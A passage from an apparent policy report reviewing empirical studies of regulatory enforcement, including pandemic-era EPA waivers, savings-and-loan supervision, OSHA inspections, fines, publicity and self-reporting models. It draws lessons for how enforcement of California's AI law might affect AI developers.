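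*Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic* (Persico and Johnson, 2020) compared American counties that had six or more industrial sites reporting toxic emissions with counties that had one to five. Using data from ground-level monitors, it estimated that fine-particle pollution rose by about 12% in the more industrial counties relative to the others after the announcement. A revised version, reported by Grist, estimated a 14% increase and found no major difference between the two groups in March of the three previous years. Pollution levels in the two groups began to diverge within days of the announcement.

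The pandemic makes this result much harder to interpret than the shutdown study's. Many states ordered people to stay at home in the same weeks, and traffic fell. If it fell further in counties with little industry, the industrial counties would look more polluted by comparison even if their factories had changed nothing. Persico and Johnson adjusted for stay-at-home orders and, using mobile-phone data, for how far people traveled, but distance traveled is only a rough measure of local emissions.

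Journal referees objected that factories might have polluted more because their workers were sick. Persico dropped every county that had reported Covid-19 cases before the announcement and got similar results. That makes illness a less likely explanation, but factories in counties with no known cases could also have been short of staff or contractors who were staying home as a precaution. An EPA spokesperson told Grist that the research offered "no support" for blaming the policy and that the agency had opened more than 460 civil cases between mid-March and the end of July.

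There is more direct evidence that firms did less testing and reporting. According to Grist, industrial facilities carried out 40% fewer smokestack tests in March and April 2020 than in the same months of 2019. Only 325 facilities told the EPA that they could not submit their water-quality reports, while more than 16,500 didn't submit them and gave no notice. Some of these would have failed to report anyway, since the total was only the fourth highest in 20 years. Lockdowns must also have prevented some tests, so we can't tell from these figures how many firms were taking advantage of the policy. Firms can resume testing in a day, but regulators may never know how much these facilities emitted while they weren't testing, because nobody can measure smokestack emissions after the fact.

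### What a record has to show

The clearest responses in these studies involve conduct that is cheap to change, quick to reverse and hard to reconstruct afterwards. Emissions that sensors recorded throughout the shutdown hardly changed. But a study of share trading during the same shutdown suggests that a record may not deter anyone if it leaves the important fact in doubt.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, furloughed 94% of its staff that winter. Company executives must publicly report trades in their own firm's shares, so their trades stayed public during the furlough. Bens and three colleagues found that these insiders' trades were nonetheless unusually profitable during the shutdown, as Bens describes in *Do Corporate Insiders Respond to Variation in SEC Scrutiny?*. They compared the trades with those made at the same time of year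 in the two years before and after, and with trades by insiders at foreign companies, whose regulators were still working. Profits averaged 0.016% of a company's market value, up from 0.011% in normal periods, according to the University of New Hampshire's *Expert Available to Comment on Market Fairness During Government Shutdown*. The university puts the difference at $800,000 or more per trade for the average company in the sample.

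To prove that a profitable trade was illegal, an investigator has to establish what the executive knew at the time, which the public filing doesn't show. A reading from a smokestack sensor needs much less interpretation. Insiders could not undo their trades when the SEC reopened, so they were betting that it would not go back and investigate. On the whole they were right, since Bens reports that the SEC later brought fewer enforcement actions over trades made during the shutdown than over earlier ones.

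Insiders also waited before acting. Bens and colleagues saw little effect in the first week, although an executive can sell shares in minutes. They suggest that insiders were unsure at first whether the shutdown would disrupt enforcement. If so, how quickly people respond depends on how soon they believe nobody is checking, as well as on how easily they can change what they do.

Even clear monitoring data is only useful if someone is willing to act on it. Coal plants' sulfur dioxide emissions rose by 18% in 2025, according to *Coal Pollution Spikes After Trump's Free Pass to Pollute*, an analysis of EPA data by the environmental campaign group NRDC. Plants burned more coal that year, but their emissions per unit of electricity also rose, by about 7%. The EPA was rolling back its pollution rules for these plants at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to weaker enforcement alone.

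## What happens when a regulator loses staff or stops enforcing

Firms that exploit a furlough or a temporary waiver know the inspectors will be back. When a regulator loses its staff for years, or decides to bring fewer cases, firms have time to make bigger changes than turning down their pollution controls. They can move into riskier lines of business, or stop paying to run equipment they installed to satisfy the rules.

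### Savings institutions without supervisors

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised most American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. In September 1983, the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas with a few months' notice. It offered employees little help with the move, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division quit. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they divided nearly 500 institutions between them. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally had no more than three institutions.

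Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used the move as a natural experiment. Texas had sought the move since the 1950s, and the official reason for it was that Dallas had better air connections, so it was not a response to anything the institutions had done. Federally chartered institutions in the district still faced the same rules as those elsewhere. A separate staff of examiners, who checked the institutions' books, lost fewer people. Even so, examinations per institution fell by 28%, and most of the remaining examinations took part of a day instead of several days. Supervision did not return to normal for about two years.

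Kandrac and Schlusche compared changes at the district's roughly 170 federally chartered institutions with changes at those elsewhere in the country. They measured risk by the share of assets in commercial property loans, loans for buying and developing land, and investments in subsidiaries that could do business the institutions themselves could not. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had recently opened these markets to savings institutions.

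By mid-1985, risky investments had risen about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere, and by the end of that year the difference exceeded 7 points. The average savings institution then had capital worth about 3.5% of its assets, so losing half the value of an extra 7 points of risky investments would have wiped out its capital. The unsupervised institutions also grew 15% to 21% more than the others. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they relied more on items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to institutions elsewhere.

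In early 1986 the other districts agreed to lend the district 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. The district's extra risk-taking stopped growing when they arrived, and their findings led to most of the more than 500 criminal referrals that followed.

The region's oil boom and bust could have produced a similar pattern, so Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas, which had little oil, with neighboring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Arkansas institutions still took more risk after the move. Commercial banks in the affected district could make the same kinds of loans but had different supervisors, and their risky lending did not change. Texas institutions, which had a reputation for recklessness, did not account for the result either.

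The resulting failures took longer to appear. Kandrac and Schlusche used institutions outside the district to estimate how much each type of risk increased the odds of failure between 1983 and 1990. Applying those estimates to the district's extra risk gave about 24 additional failures, which cost the federal deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. This calculation is rough because the same kind of loan may have been more or less risky in Texas than elsewhere. Supervisors in the district were also slower to close insolvent institutions. Institutions that failed there were about three times as likely as those that failed elsewhere to have had too little capital a year earlier.

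Most of this evidence is about risk-taking rather than lawbreaking, because the new loans were generally legal. Supervisors had restrained institutions partly by visiting them, questioning the quality of their assets and pressing their boards to fix problems. The study is therefore a poor measure of what penalties alone achieve, but a useful comparison for AI safety frameworks, under which developers have to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Institutions with plenty of capital responded as strongly as those close to insolvency, so desperation doesn't explain the result. Savings institutions did have an unusual reason to gamble, however, because their owners kept the profits while the insurance fund absorbed many of the losses.

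### Coal plants after closer oversight ends

The EPA classifies an area whose air exceeds a national pollution limit as "non-attainment". Large plants there face more inspections, must install pollution controls and must meet individual emission limits. Once the air meets the national limit, the state can ask the EPA to lift the classification. The state must show how it will keep the air clean for at least ten years, but regulators watch the plants less closely once the classification is lifted.

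In *When the regulator goes home*, Walter and Raff (2019) followed boilers at American coal plants from 1995 to 2016. When an area was no longer classified as non-attainment, boilers that had installed controls because of that classification emitted 16% more nitrogen oxides. Their emission rate rose by 9%, so running more did not explain the whole increase. Operators had used their controls less and switched to cheaper, lower-quality coal. Emissions did not rise at boilers with what Walter and Raff call "set it and forget it" equipment, which costs little to run once installed.

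Nitrogen oxides are one of the two gases that smokestack sensors recorded throughout the 2018–19 shutdown, when emissions barely changed. Monitoring therefore seems to restrain plants only while they expect someone to use the records against them. However, Walter and Raff note that regulators enforce individual emission limits less strictly, if at all, after an area leaves non-attainment. Some plants may have been doing what the rules now allowed, and the study can't separate this from the effect of weaker enforcement.

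### Tax and securities regulators with fewer resources

Companies often decide how far to rely on favorable readings of tax law that auditors might reject. *Do IRS Audits Deter Corporate Tax Avoidance?* (Hoopes, Mescall and Pittman, 2012) compared American public companies facing different chances of an audit by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Raising that chance from 19% to 37% increased the tax they paid by about 7%, or nearly 2% of their income. This suggests that halving the audit rate would modestly reduce the tax each company pays, though a company with $1 billion in income would still save almost $20 million.

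Companies may also react to a budget cut before it reduces the number of audits. Hannah Smith Antinozzi and Danielle Stanley studied 10,992 companies from 2011 to 2021 and found that they took more aggressive tax positions when the IRS's projected budget for the following year was smaller. According to the American Accounting Association's *Companies Take More Aggressive Tax Positions When IRS Budgets Get Cut* (2024), the projected budget mattered more than recent audit rates. But the period covers only eleven annual budgets, and Congress cut the corporate tax rate partway through, so it is hard to separate the effect of a national budget from other changes in the same year.

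Other research measures what a tax authority finds when it has less money, not how companies behave. Nessa, Schwab and colleagues (2020), in *How do IRS Resources Affect the Corporate Audit Process?*, used confidential audit data and found that the IRS was more likely to propose extra tax, and proposed larger amounts, when it had more resources. Erin Towery, one of the researchers, said in CBS News' *IRS budgets cuts costing the feds billions of dollars* that revenue fell after cuts mostly because the agency audited fewer returns.

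Some evidence also suggests that companies dislike audits even when they have little to hide. From 2004, the IRS audited companies with at least $10 million in assets much more often than slightly smaller ones. The gap in audit rates reached 13.7 percentage points, up from 7.5 in the two previous years. *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds* (DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari, 2025) found that companies near the threshold responded by reporting about $500,000 less in assets, which put many just below it. But those companies showed no sign of taking more aggressive tax positions, so they may mainly have wanted to avoid the expense of an audit.

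The IRS has since lost far more staff. *Corporate Audits Remain High Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the agency's examination and collection workforce fell by about a quarter, from 38,991 to 29,722. Yet the IRS closed more audits of the largest corporations in fiscal 2025 than in either of the two previous years. A regulator that protects its most important work can lose staff without a proportional drop in its scrutiny of the biggest firms. However, audits can take years, so some of those closed in 2025 probably began before the cuts.

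SEC enforcement actions fell by 22% in Paul Atkins's first full fiscal year as chairman, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. The agency says case counts are an incomplete measure of its effectiveness. They also can't show whether companies disclosed less or committed more fraud.

### The American enforcement retreat of 2025 and 2026

The sharpest recent decline in US environmental enforcement is in lawsuits, which the Justice Department files on the EPA's behalf in serious or complex cases. The department filed 16 civil lawsuits in the year after Donald Trump's second inauguration, according to *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term* (2026), a report by the watchdog group Environmental Integrity Project. It had filed 67 in the first year of Joe Biden's presidency, 86 in the first year of Trump's first term and 127 in the first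 year of Barack Obama's second term.

The US government lost enforcement staff and became less willing to sue. At least a third of the lawyers in the Justice Department's environment division left within a year, according to Inside Climate News' *Under Trump, EPA’s Enforcement of Environmental Laws Collapses, Report Finds*. In a March 2025 memo, the EPA told staff to get a political appointee's approval before taking any action that would "unduly burden" energy production. In a second memo, in December, it told them to try informal help before formal enforcement in most cases. *Making America Polluted Again* (Sellers, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) found that every type of inspection it covered also became less frequent in 2025, and that inspections under the toxic-substances law fell by 36%.

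An EPA spokesperson dismissed the Environmental Integrity Project's analysis as "an erroneous report from a left-wing group". In March 2026 the agency announced that it had concluded 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years (EPA 2026). Both counts can be correct, because EPA counted cases that ended, many of which began under the previous administration. Its fiscal year also started in October 2024, more than three months before Trump took office, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* points out.

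Most of the EPA's cases were also fairly small. The Environmental Integrity Project counts 2,000 administrative cases in fiscal 2025. The EPA handles these without going to court, and they generally concern less serious violations. Of these, 556 involved drinking-water rules, compared with 152 in fiscal 2021. The large penalties came mostly from lawsuits. *The Laws Still Exist, the Consequences Don’t*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, reports that the Justice Department filed settlements worth $590 million in civil environmental penalties in the 19 days before the inauguration and imposed $15.1 million in the months after it.

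Polluters now face a smaller chance of an inspection and a much smaller chance of a lawsuit. Little is known yet about how they have responded, because research on the decline in enforcement has so far almost entirely counted enforcement actions. Studies that compare firms' behavior before and after the decline will need several years of data.

Foreign bribery provided an unusual test in 2025, when a US order abruptly weakened enforcement but left the law in place. On 10 February Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans companies from bribing foreign officials. The pause was to last 180 days and could be renewed once. According to NYU's *Implications of Pausing FCPA Enforcement* (2025), the attorney general could make exceptions, and bribery remained illegal because a president can't repeal a statute.

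Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2025), in *Making Bribery Profitable Again?*, looked at the share prices of 261 companies that had previously been investigated or faced enforcement under the act. They used other firms' share prices to predict each company's return without the order. On the day of the order, the companies' shares rose by 0.69 percentage points more than predicted, adding about $39 billion to their combined value. The average gain was $160 million, close to the average penalty under the act of $150 million. Shares in 236 similar multinationals with no such history showed no unusual gain, which suggests that investors weren't simply expecting lower compliance costs for everyone.

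Twelve of the companies were under a disclosed investigation at the time, and their shares gained about 4.2 percentage points more than predicted over the week. Investors may have expected those companies to escape punishment for bribes they had already paid. That would raise the share price even if no company ever paid another bribe, so the gains don't measure any change in conduct. They do suggest that investors had taken the threat of enforcement seriously and didn't expect customers or partners to impose equivalent penalties once that threat weakened.

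### Why pollution fell while enforcement declined

American air pollution kept falling through nearly two decades of declining federal enforcement, which is odd if weaker enforcement leads firms to pollute more. In Legal Planet's *What Happened to EPA Enforcement?*, law professor Dan Farber describes this puzzle. The EPA sent the Justice Department 327 civil cases in the first year of Obama's presidency and 60 by the end of Biden's. Criminal enforcement actions fell from 372 in 2005 to 121. Inspections declined less, from about 11,000 in 2013 to 8,500 in 2024.

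The numbers may exaggerate the decline in enforcement. Farber suggests that the EPA may have learned to concentrate on the worst violations, and that more inspections may have ended with a firm quietly fixing the problem. Because inspections fell much less than court cases, firms still faced a substantial risk of being caught.

Total pollution can also fall while each remaining plant pollutes more. Cheap gas from fracking led many coal plants to close, and some manufacturing moved to China. Walter and Raff found a 16% increase in nitrogen oxide emissions. If half of all equally dirty coal plants closed and the rest each emitted 16% more, total emissions would still fall by 42%. These changes can't explain the whole decline, since Farber notes evidence that air pollution laws also contributed.

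Those laws could keep working with less enforcement because firms have already paid for the equipment. Suppose a boiler emitted 100 tons before its owner installed controls and 40 tons afterwards. If closer oversight then ended and emissions rose by 16%, the boiler would emit about 46 tons, still less than half the original amount. In the same study, however, plants kept the full benefit only where the controls were cheap to run.

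Permits have a similar lasting effect. New plants and old plants undergoing major modifications need modern pollution controls to get a permit. The authority can therefore influence a plant's design before it starts running, without having to catch a violation later. Even if inspections became rarer, permits would matter more over time as new plants replaced old ones. California's AI law gives the state no comparable power over a model's release.

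State governments can also enforce federal pollution limits, and environmental groups can sue violators. They probably made up for some of the federal decline, but they haven't made up for all of it. In January 2026 the EPA listed 697 facilities with high-priority air violations more than 34 months old. The Environmental Integrity Project found that only 12% of them had faced formal enforcement action by the EPA or a state in the past year. For long-standing serious water violations, the figure was 2%. The listings can be out of date, but these rates are low enough that state action is unlikely to be the main explanation.

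Firms may also take time to notice that enforcement has weakened. Savings institutions took more risk within about a year of losing their supervisors, so a delay of two decades seems too long for everyday operating decisions. A delay that long is more plausible for equipment, because a plant may not need to replace its pollution controls for many years. Plant closures, installed equipment and permits probably explain most of the long fall in pollution, while enforcement has more influence on how carefully firms run their existing equipment.

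The fall in emissions may now have stopped. Climate Power's *Pollution Increased Last Year Even After the Trump Administration Argued It Wouldn’t*, a campaign group's summary of reporting by Politico, describes the 2025 rise in emissions as the largest in more than two decades. Increased coal burning would account for some of that rise even if every plant had complied fully. A better test would compare emission rates at plants with different kinds of controls. If rates rose only where controls are expensive to run, operators were probably cutting back on them, and higher electricity demand could not be the whole explanation.

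## What more inspections, larger fines and publicity achieve

Regulators also sometimes step up enforcement, and researchers have studied some of those cases by assigning inspections at random. The results help to separate the effects of more frequent inspections, better-targeted inspections, larger fines and publicity about violations. They are less direct evidence of what happens when a regulator gives up one of these tools, because firms may keep some of the improvements they made under pressure.

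### Random inspections of American workplaces

Regulators usually inspect firms they suspect, so inspected firms can look worse than others even if inspections help. Random selection avoids this problem. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were not picked, all in high-injury industries. Inspections reduced injuries by about 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, with no detectable effect on sales or employment. The US Department of Labor, in a review with the same title, rates the causal evidence as only "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which inspectors drew the names, so they built their own comparison group.

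A federal lottery provided a cleaner test of inspections. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, used it to select workplaces for inspection from those with injury rates two to four times the national average. Researchers followed 13,251 of these workplaces. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a review by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the research, reports the results of the analysis planned in advance. The selected workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time.

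That figure probably understates the effect, because OSHA never visited about a fifth of the workplaces it selected and visited about a quarter of those it didn't select within three years. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries, over five years. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per serious injury prevented. The paper calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by visiting the workplaces where it expected to prevent the most.

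### Why doubling inspections did little in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, ran an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator doubled its inspections of a randomly chosen group of industrial plants and had to assign the extra visits at random too. Inspectors cited these plants for violations twice as often as other plants. But the regulator was no more likely to penalize them, and their compliance improved only slightly.

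Duflo and colleagues explain in the notes to their data that the regulator often penalized extreme violators, and that it followed up the random inspections in the same way as its own. But the random inspections found fewer extreme violators. When it chose which plants to inspect, the regulator visited those it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year, and half of all plants less than once a year. The extra visits therefore went largely to plants whose violations it was unlikely to punish.

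The extra visits achieved so little because the probability of enforcement is the chance that a violation is detected multiplied by the chance that a detected violation is penalized. Suppose the regulator penalizes 1% of the ordinary violations it detects. Doubling the chance of detection from 40% to 80% then raises the probability of enforcement from 0.4% to 0.8%, a change too small for a plant manager to notice. If the regulator penalizes half of the extreme violations it detects, the same increase in detection raises the probability from 20% to 40%.

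Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. This estimate depends on their model of how the regulator picks plants, because the experiment did not directly compare the two kinds of inspection. They also found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, so its choices could have been better.

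Random inspections may have worked better in the United States because the federal lottery covered only workplaces that were already dangerous. OSHA inspectors also cite every violation they observe and calculate a penalty for it, so a visit is more likely to have consequences.

There are so few frontier AI developers that regulators have little need to choose among them. They could still repeat the Gujarat result if one office collected more reports and incident notices while the attorney general seldom sued, because developers' risk of being penalized would hardly rise.

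### Fines that other firms notice

American paper mills responded strongly to fines, including fines on other mills. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 large mills from 1988 to 1996. Mills had to report their discharges into rivers every month, so the researchers could see violations whether or not an inspector had visited. The mills committed 423 violations, and the authorities issued just 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

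Shimshack and Ward estimate that fining a mill lowered the violation rate across its whole state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of this was general deterrence, the effect of a sanction on firms that only saw it happen. They could not detect any extra improvement at the fined mill. Violations were already uncommon, at just over 2% of mills in an average month, so a two-thirds reduction would mean about 7 mills in every 1,000 instead of 20.

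The authorities also issued 44 formal orders and notices that carried no fine, and these had no detectable effect. An additional inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an additional fine. Inspections may still have been necessary. Inspectors already visited each mill about once a year, partly to check that its reports were accurate, and the data can't show what would have happened without those visits.

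Violations probably did not fall after fines merely because mills were recovering from an unusually bad period. Bad periods at these mills lasted no more than about three months, while a fine came on average more than five months after the violation. Shimshack and Ward also found that after a fine, mills reported similar compliance whether or not an inspector was present, which is some evidence that they were not responding by hiding violations. However, an authority that starts fining may also be getting stricter in other ways that the data do not record. Only eight of the 23 authorities issued any of the fines, so a few unusual states could strongly influence the result.

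The size of a fine seems to have mattered less than whether there was one. In Shimshack and Ward's estimates, a 1% larger fine went with 0.11% fewer violations, so doubling the fine would reduce violations by only about 7%. This figure is rough because the calculation also includes years with no fine. $48,000 was probably a small sum for a large mill, so a fine may have mattered mainly as evidence that the authority was willing to punish.

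Large companies may be especially hard to influence with inspections alone. Gray and Shadbegian found in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (2005) that paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions than other mills did.

### Heavier fines in Florida

In June 2012 the EPA reviewed Florida's environmental regulator and found it too slow and too lenient with plants labeled high-priority violators. Florida then fined these plants more heavily and monitored them more closely, but did not noticeably change how it treated other violators. *When Threats Become Credible* (Blundell, 2019) compared Florida's factories with factories in Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina before and after the review.

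Noncompliance fell by 31% among plants that had been high-priority violators and by 43% among plants that had committed only ordinary violations. The ordinary violators did not face higher fines for another ordinary violation, but they had more to lose if the regulator moved them into the high-priority group. The theory of escalating enforcement predicts this response. Plants also reduced their emissions by about 12% to 32%, depending on the group, although the smallest of these reductions was not statistically significant.

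It is unclear how much of this was due to the fines. Compliance rose within a year of the review, but average fines did not rise until 2014. Plants may have expected higher fines or responded to the extra monitoring, which began in 2013. The increase in fines was also not statistically distinguishable from the trend in other states. The review could have changed what plants expected from the regulator in general, as well as the size of the fines they expected. That may explain why Florida's plants improved so much even though Blundell and colleagues found little benefit when they simulated doubling such fines.

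A regulator under federal pressure might also have closed old cases to improve its record. The fall in emissions suggests that plants did change, though some of the figures were the plants' own reports or engineering estimates. Since the study depends on events in one state, Blundell repeated the analysis as if each of the other 49 states had received the review. Only three showed a statistically significant improvement, about as many as chance would produce.

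Federal attention to individual plants seems to have had a similar effect. The EPA kept a monthly watch list to push states to deal with some of their high-priority violators. *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (Evans, 2016) found that a plant's probability of violation fell by 10 to 15 percentage points after it was first listed. The EPA designed the list for internal use and began publishing names from it only in late 2011, so public embarrassment may not explain the effect.

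### Press releases about safety violations

OSHA's press releases provide better evidence on the effect of publicity. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of American workplaces a year, so most employers have little direct experience of enforcement. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not make these cutoffs public.

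Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. An employer with penalties of $41,000 is probably much like one with penalties of $39,000, but OSHA was considerably more likely to issue a press release about the first. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), puts the difference at 25 to 30 percentage points. Johnson then counted the violations that inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers. He excluded inspections prompted by an accident or complaint, because publicity might change how often workers complain.

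Inspectors found 73% fewer violations at these neighboring workplaces after a press release. By comparison, a typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace itself by 48%, according to an estimate cited in *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research. Severe accidents also became less common near the employers named in press releases, so workplaces were not just getting better at paperwork.

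Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release, because many workplaces respond to the same news. According to Johnson's 2022 presentation, workplaces up to 50 kilometers away improved on average 75% as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected them. At that rate, 280 workplaces would improve as much as 210 inspected ones. The 2017 draft gave a more cautious figure of at least 40 inspections, so the number depends heavily on assumptions.

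Employers improved only where labor unions were strong. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions, but only if they have enough bargaining power to hurt an employer that refuses. Publicity may therefore do little if nobody who learns about a violation can penalize the firm for it.

An AI developer's staff might have that power if they would be hard to replace. OSHA's press releases described violations that inspectors had confirmed and penalized. But California exempts developers' incident reports from its public-records law, so an official account of a violation might become public only if the attorney general sued. With fewer lawsuits, employees and customers would have less reliable information to act on.

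### Which tools would matter for AI developers

The paper mills are probably a better guide to the AI industry than OSHA's press releases. On average, each authority in Shimshack and Ward's study oversaw about nine large mills, only slightly more than the number of developers that California's AI law covers. With so few firms in the industry, a press release can't have the effect of 210 inspections, but every developer would hear about a competitor's fine even without one.

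A first fine could therefore have a large effect, even under California's cap of $1 million per violation. The comparison with mills is limited, though, because a developer deciding whether to delay a major release has far more at stake. A mill may save little by neglecting its equipment, so even a small fine can change its decision. Seeing a competitor fined $1 million might convince a developer that the law will be enforced, but also that it can afford the fine.

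More frequent inspections would probably help most where an authority has no independent way to check what developers report. Shimshack and Ward found only a modest benefit from additional inspections, but the mills they studied were already inspected annually and faced criminal penalties for false reports. An AI regulator that had no audits or inspections might gain much more from its first few.

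### Can the results be read backwards?

If one fine reduces violations at paper mills by two-thirds, ending fines may roughly triple them. Suppose a state's mills would commit 100 violations a year if the authority never fined anyone. Shimshack and Ward's estimates imply about 36 violations in the year after a fine and 73 in the year after that. The second-year estimate is imprecise, so the effect may disappear even sooner. An authority that stopped fining could expect to lose most of the benefit within two or three years. But most mills would probably still comply in most months, because they did so even when fines were rare and they had seen no recent one.

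Managers' beliefs about enforcement may change much more slowly when it declines than when it increases. Suppose a mill's managers think their regulator is equally likely to be strict, fining one violation in five, or lax, fining one in fifty. If they see one fine, the probability that the regulator is strict rises from 50% to 91%. If they see one violation go unpunished, it falls only to 45%, because even a strict regulator doesn't fine most violations. After a fine, it would take 12 unpunished violations in a row to bring the probability back below 50%. In practice, the effect of a fine fades faster than this, because managers also give less weight to old evidence, since the regulator may have changed.

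Few breaches by AI developers are likely to become public each year, so developers could need several years to learn from experience alone that an authority had stopped suing. If no authority has ever fined a developer, developers' fear of enforcement may already be too low to fall much further.

Some safety improvements, such as pollution controls that are cheap to run, last without further effort. A guard fitted to a machine after an inspection keeps protecting workers whether or not the inspector returns, which may be why the federal safety inspections reduced injuries over five years. But at paper mills, the estimated effect of an inspection was only a sixth as large in its second year, perhaps because inspectors there mainly found maintenance problems, which can recur. Florida's improvements lasted until at least 2017, but the state was still imposing higher fines then, so this doesn't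 show that the improvements would have lasted without them.

Raising enforcement also affects different firms than cutting it does. In the earlier example, where a sanctioned firm loses 100, cutting the enforcement probability from 30% to 10% affected only firms that would gain between 10 and 30 from a breach. Raising it from 30% to 50% would affect only firms that would gain between 30 and 50, so a study of the increase can't show how many firms would respond to the cut. A regulator could find that tougher enforcement barely reduced violations and still see widespread violations after a cut.

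Openly withdrawing enforcement could also have a faster effect than any of these studies suggest. Florida's plants improved before average fines went up, apparently because they expected the regulator to become stricter. Firms could react just as early to news that a regulator is about to become more lenient, as American companies seem to do when the IRS faces a budget cut.

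## When firms and their auditors report violations

Regulators learn about many violations from the firms that commit them. American paper mills had to report their own discharges every month, and California relies on AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If enforcement weakens, regulators may lose this information, because a firm that doesn't expect to be caught has less reason to report its own violations.

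### When reporting costs less than silence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, extended the economic model of enforcement to offenders who can turn themselves in. Suppose a firm has already broken a rule. If it stays silent, it faces a penalty F with probability p, so silence costs it pF on average. If it reports the violation, it pays a smaller penalty r for certain. A risk-neutral firm reports when

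r ≤ pF.

Suppose F is 100 and r is 20. At p = 0.30, staying silent costs a firm 30 on average, so it saves 10 by reporting. At p = 0.10, silence costs 10 on average, so reporting costs twice as much. If 50 firms have each committed such a violation, all 50 report when p is 0.30. When p is 0.10, none report, and the authority sanctions about five.

Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of self-reporting. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect the people who report, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. But the penalty for reporting, r, has to be only just below the expected penalty for not reporting, pF, or more firms will commit violations. If r is 20 and pF is 30, a firm that would gain 25 from a violation will commit it, report it and keep 5. Without the option to report, the expected penalty of 30 would have deterred it. If p then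 falls to 0.10, the authority can keep firms reporting by lowering r to 10. It will still find out about violations, but a penalty of only 10 will deter firms much less.

Reputational damage makes firms less willing to report violations. Suppose a firm loses another 50 in reputation whenever a violation becomes public. It would then lose 20 + 50, or 70, by reporting, compared with an expected loss of 0.30 × 150, or 45, by staying silent at p = 0.30. Even a full pardon wouldn't persuade this firm to report, since it would still lose 50. Confidential reporting avoids much of the reputational loss, which is an argument for California's decision to exempt incident reports from its public-records law. However, it also keeps customers and employees from learning what happened. Reputation can also encourage reporting if people forgive a firm that comes forward. If the firm lost only 15 in reputation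 by reporting, its total loss would be 35, less than the 45 it expects to lose by staying silent, so it would report.

All of this assumes that the firm knows whether it committed a violation. Often it has to investigate to find out, and it may prefer not to. Suppose a firm thinks there is an even chance that it has an undiscovered violation, and an internal audit that would find any violation costs 2. At p = 0.30, the expected cost of not auditing is half of 30, or 15. Auditing costs 2 plus a half chance of paying 20, or 12 in expectation, so the firm audits. At p = 0.22, the firm would still report a violation it knew about, because 20 is less than 22. But auditing still has an expected cost of 12, while not auditing now has an expected cost of 11, so the firm doesn't audit. In this example, as p falls, the firm stops looking for violations before it would stop reporting known ones. The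 example leaves out another reason to audit, which is that a firm may want to fix problems before they do damage.

### What companies disclosed to the EPA

The EPA's Audit Policy, finalized in 1995, closely matches the model. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic audit, reports it promptly and fixes it can avoid the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule.

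Companies have mostly used the policy to disclose minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) examined every case in the policy's public docket from 1994 to 1999 and compared the disclosed violations with those that regulators had detected. According to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, a later study that summarizes their results, more than 90% of the disclosures were for reporting and recordkeeping violations.

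Some companies probably did confess their paperwork errors and hide their pollution, but the policy's terms also contributed to the pattern. It doesn't cover violations that a company discovers through monitoring the law already requires, so a plant couldn't use it for an illegal emission recorded by a legally required smokestack sensor. Missing paperwork also costs little to correct, and a regulator can sometimes discover the gap by checking its own files. In the model, r is close to zero for such a violation, while p may be fairly high. A buried drum of waste has a lower p and costs far more to clean up.

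Even minor confessions might be useful if they showed which firms were trying to comply. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators treated self-reports as such a sign and moved enforcement resources away from the firms that made them. Toffel and Short also found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, so the regulators' approach seems to have been reasonable on the whole. However, those firms volunteered, so they may have been planning to improve anyway.

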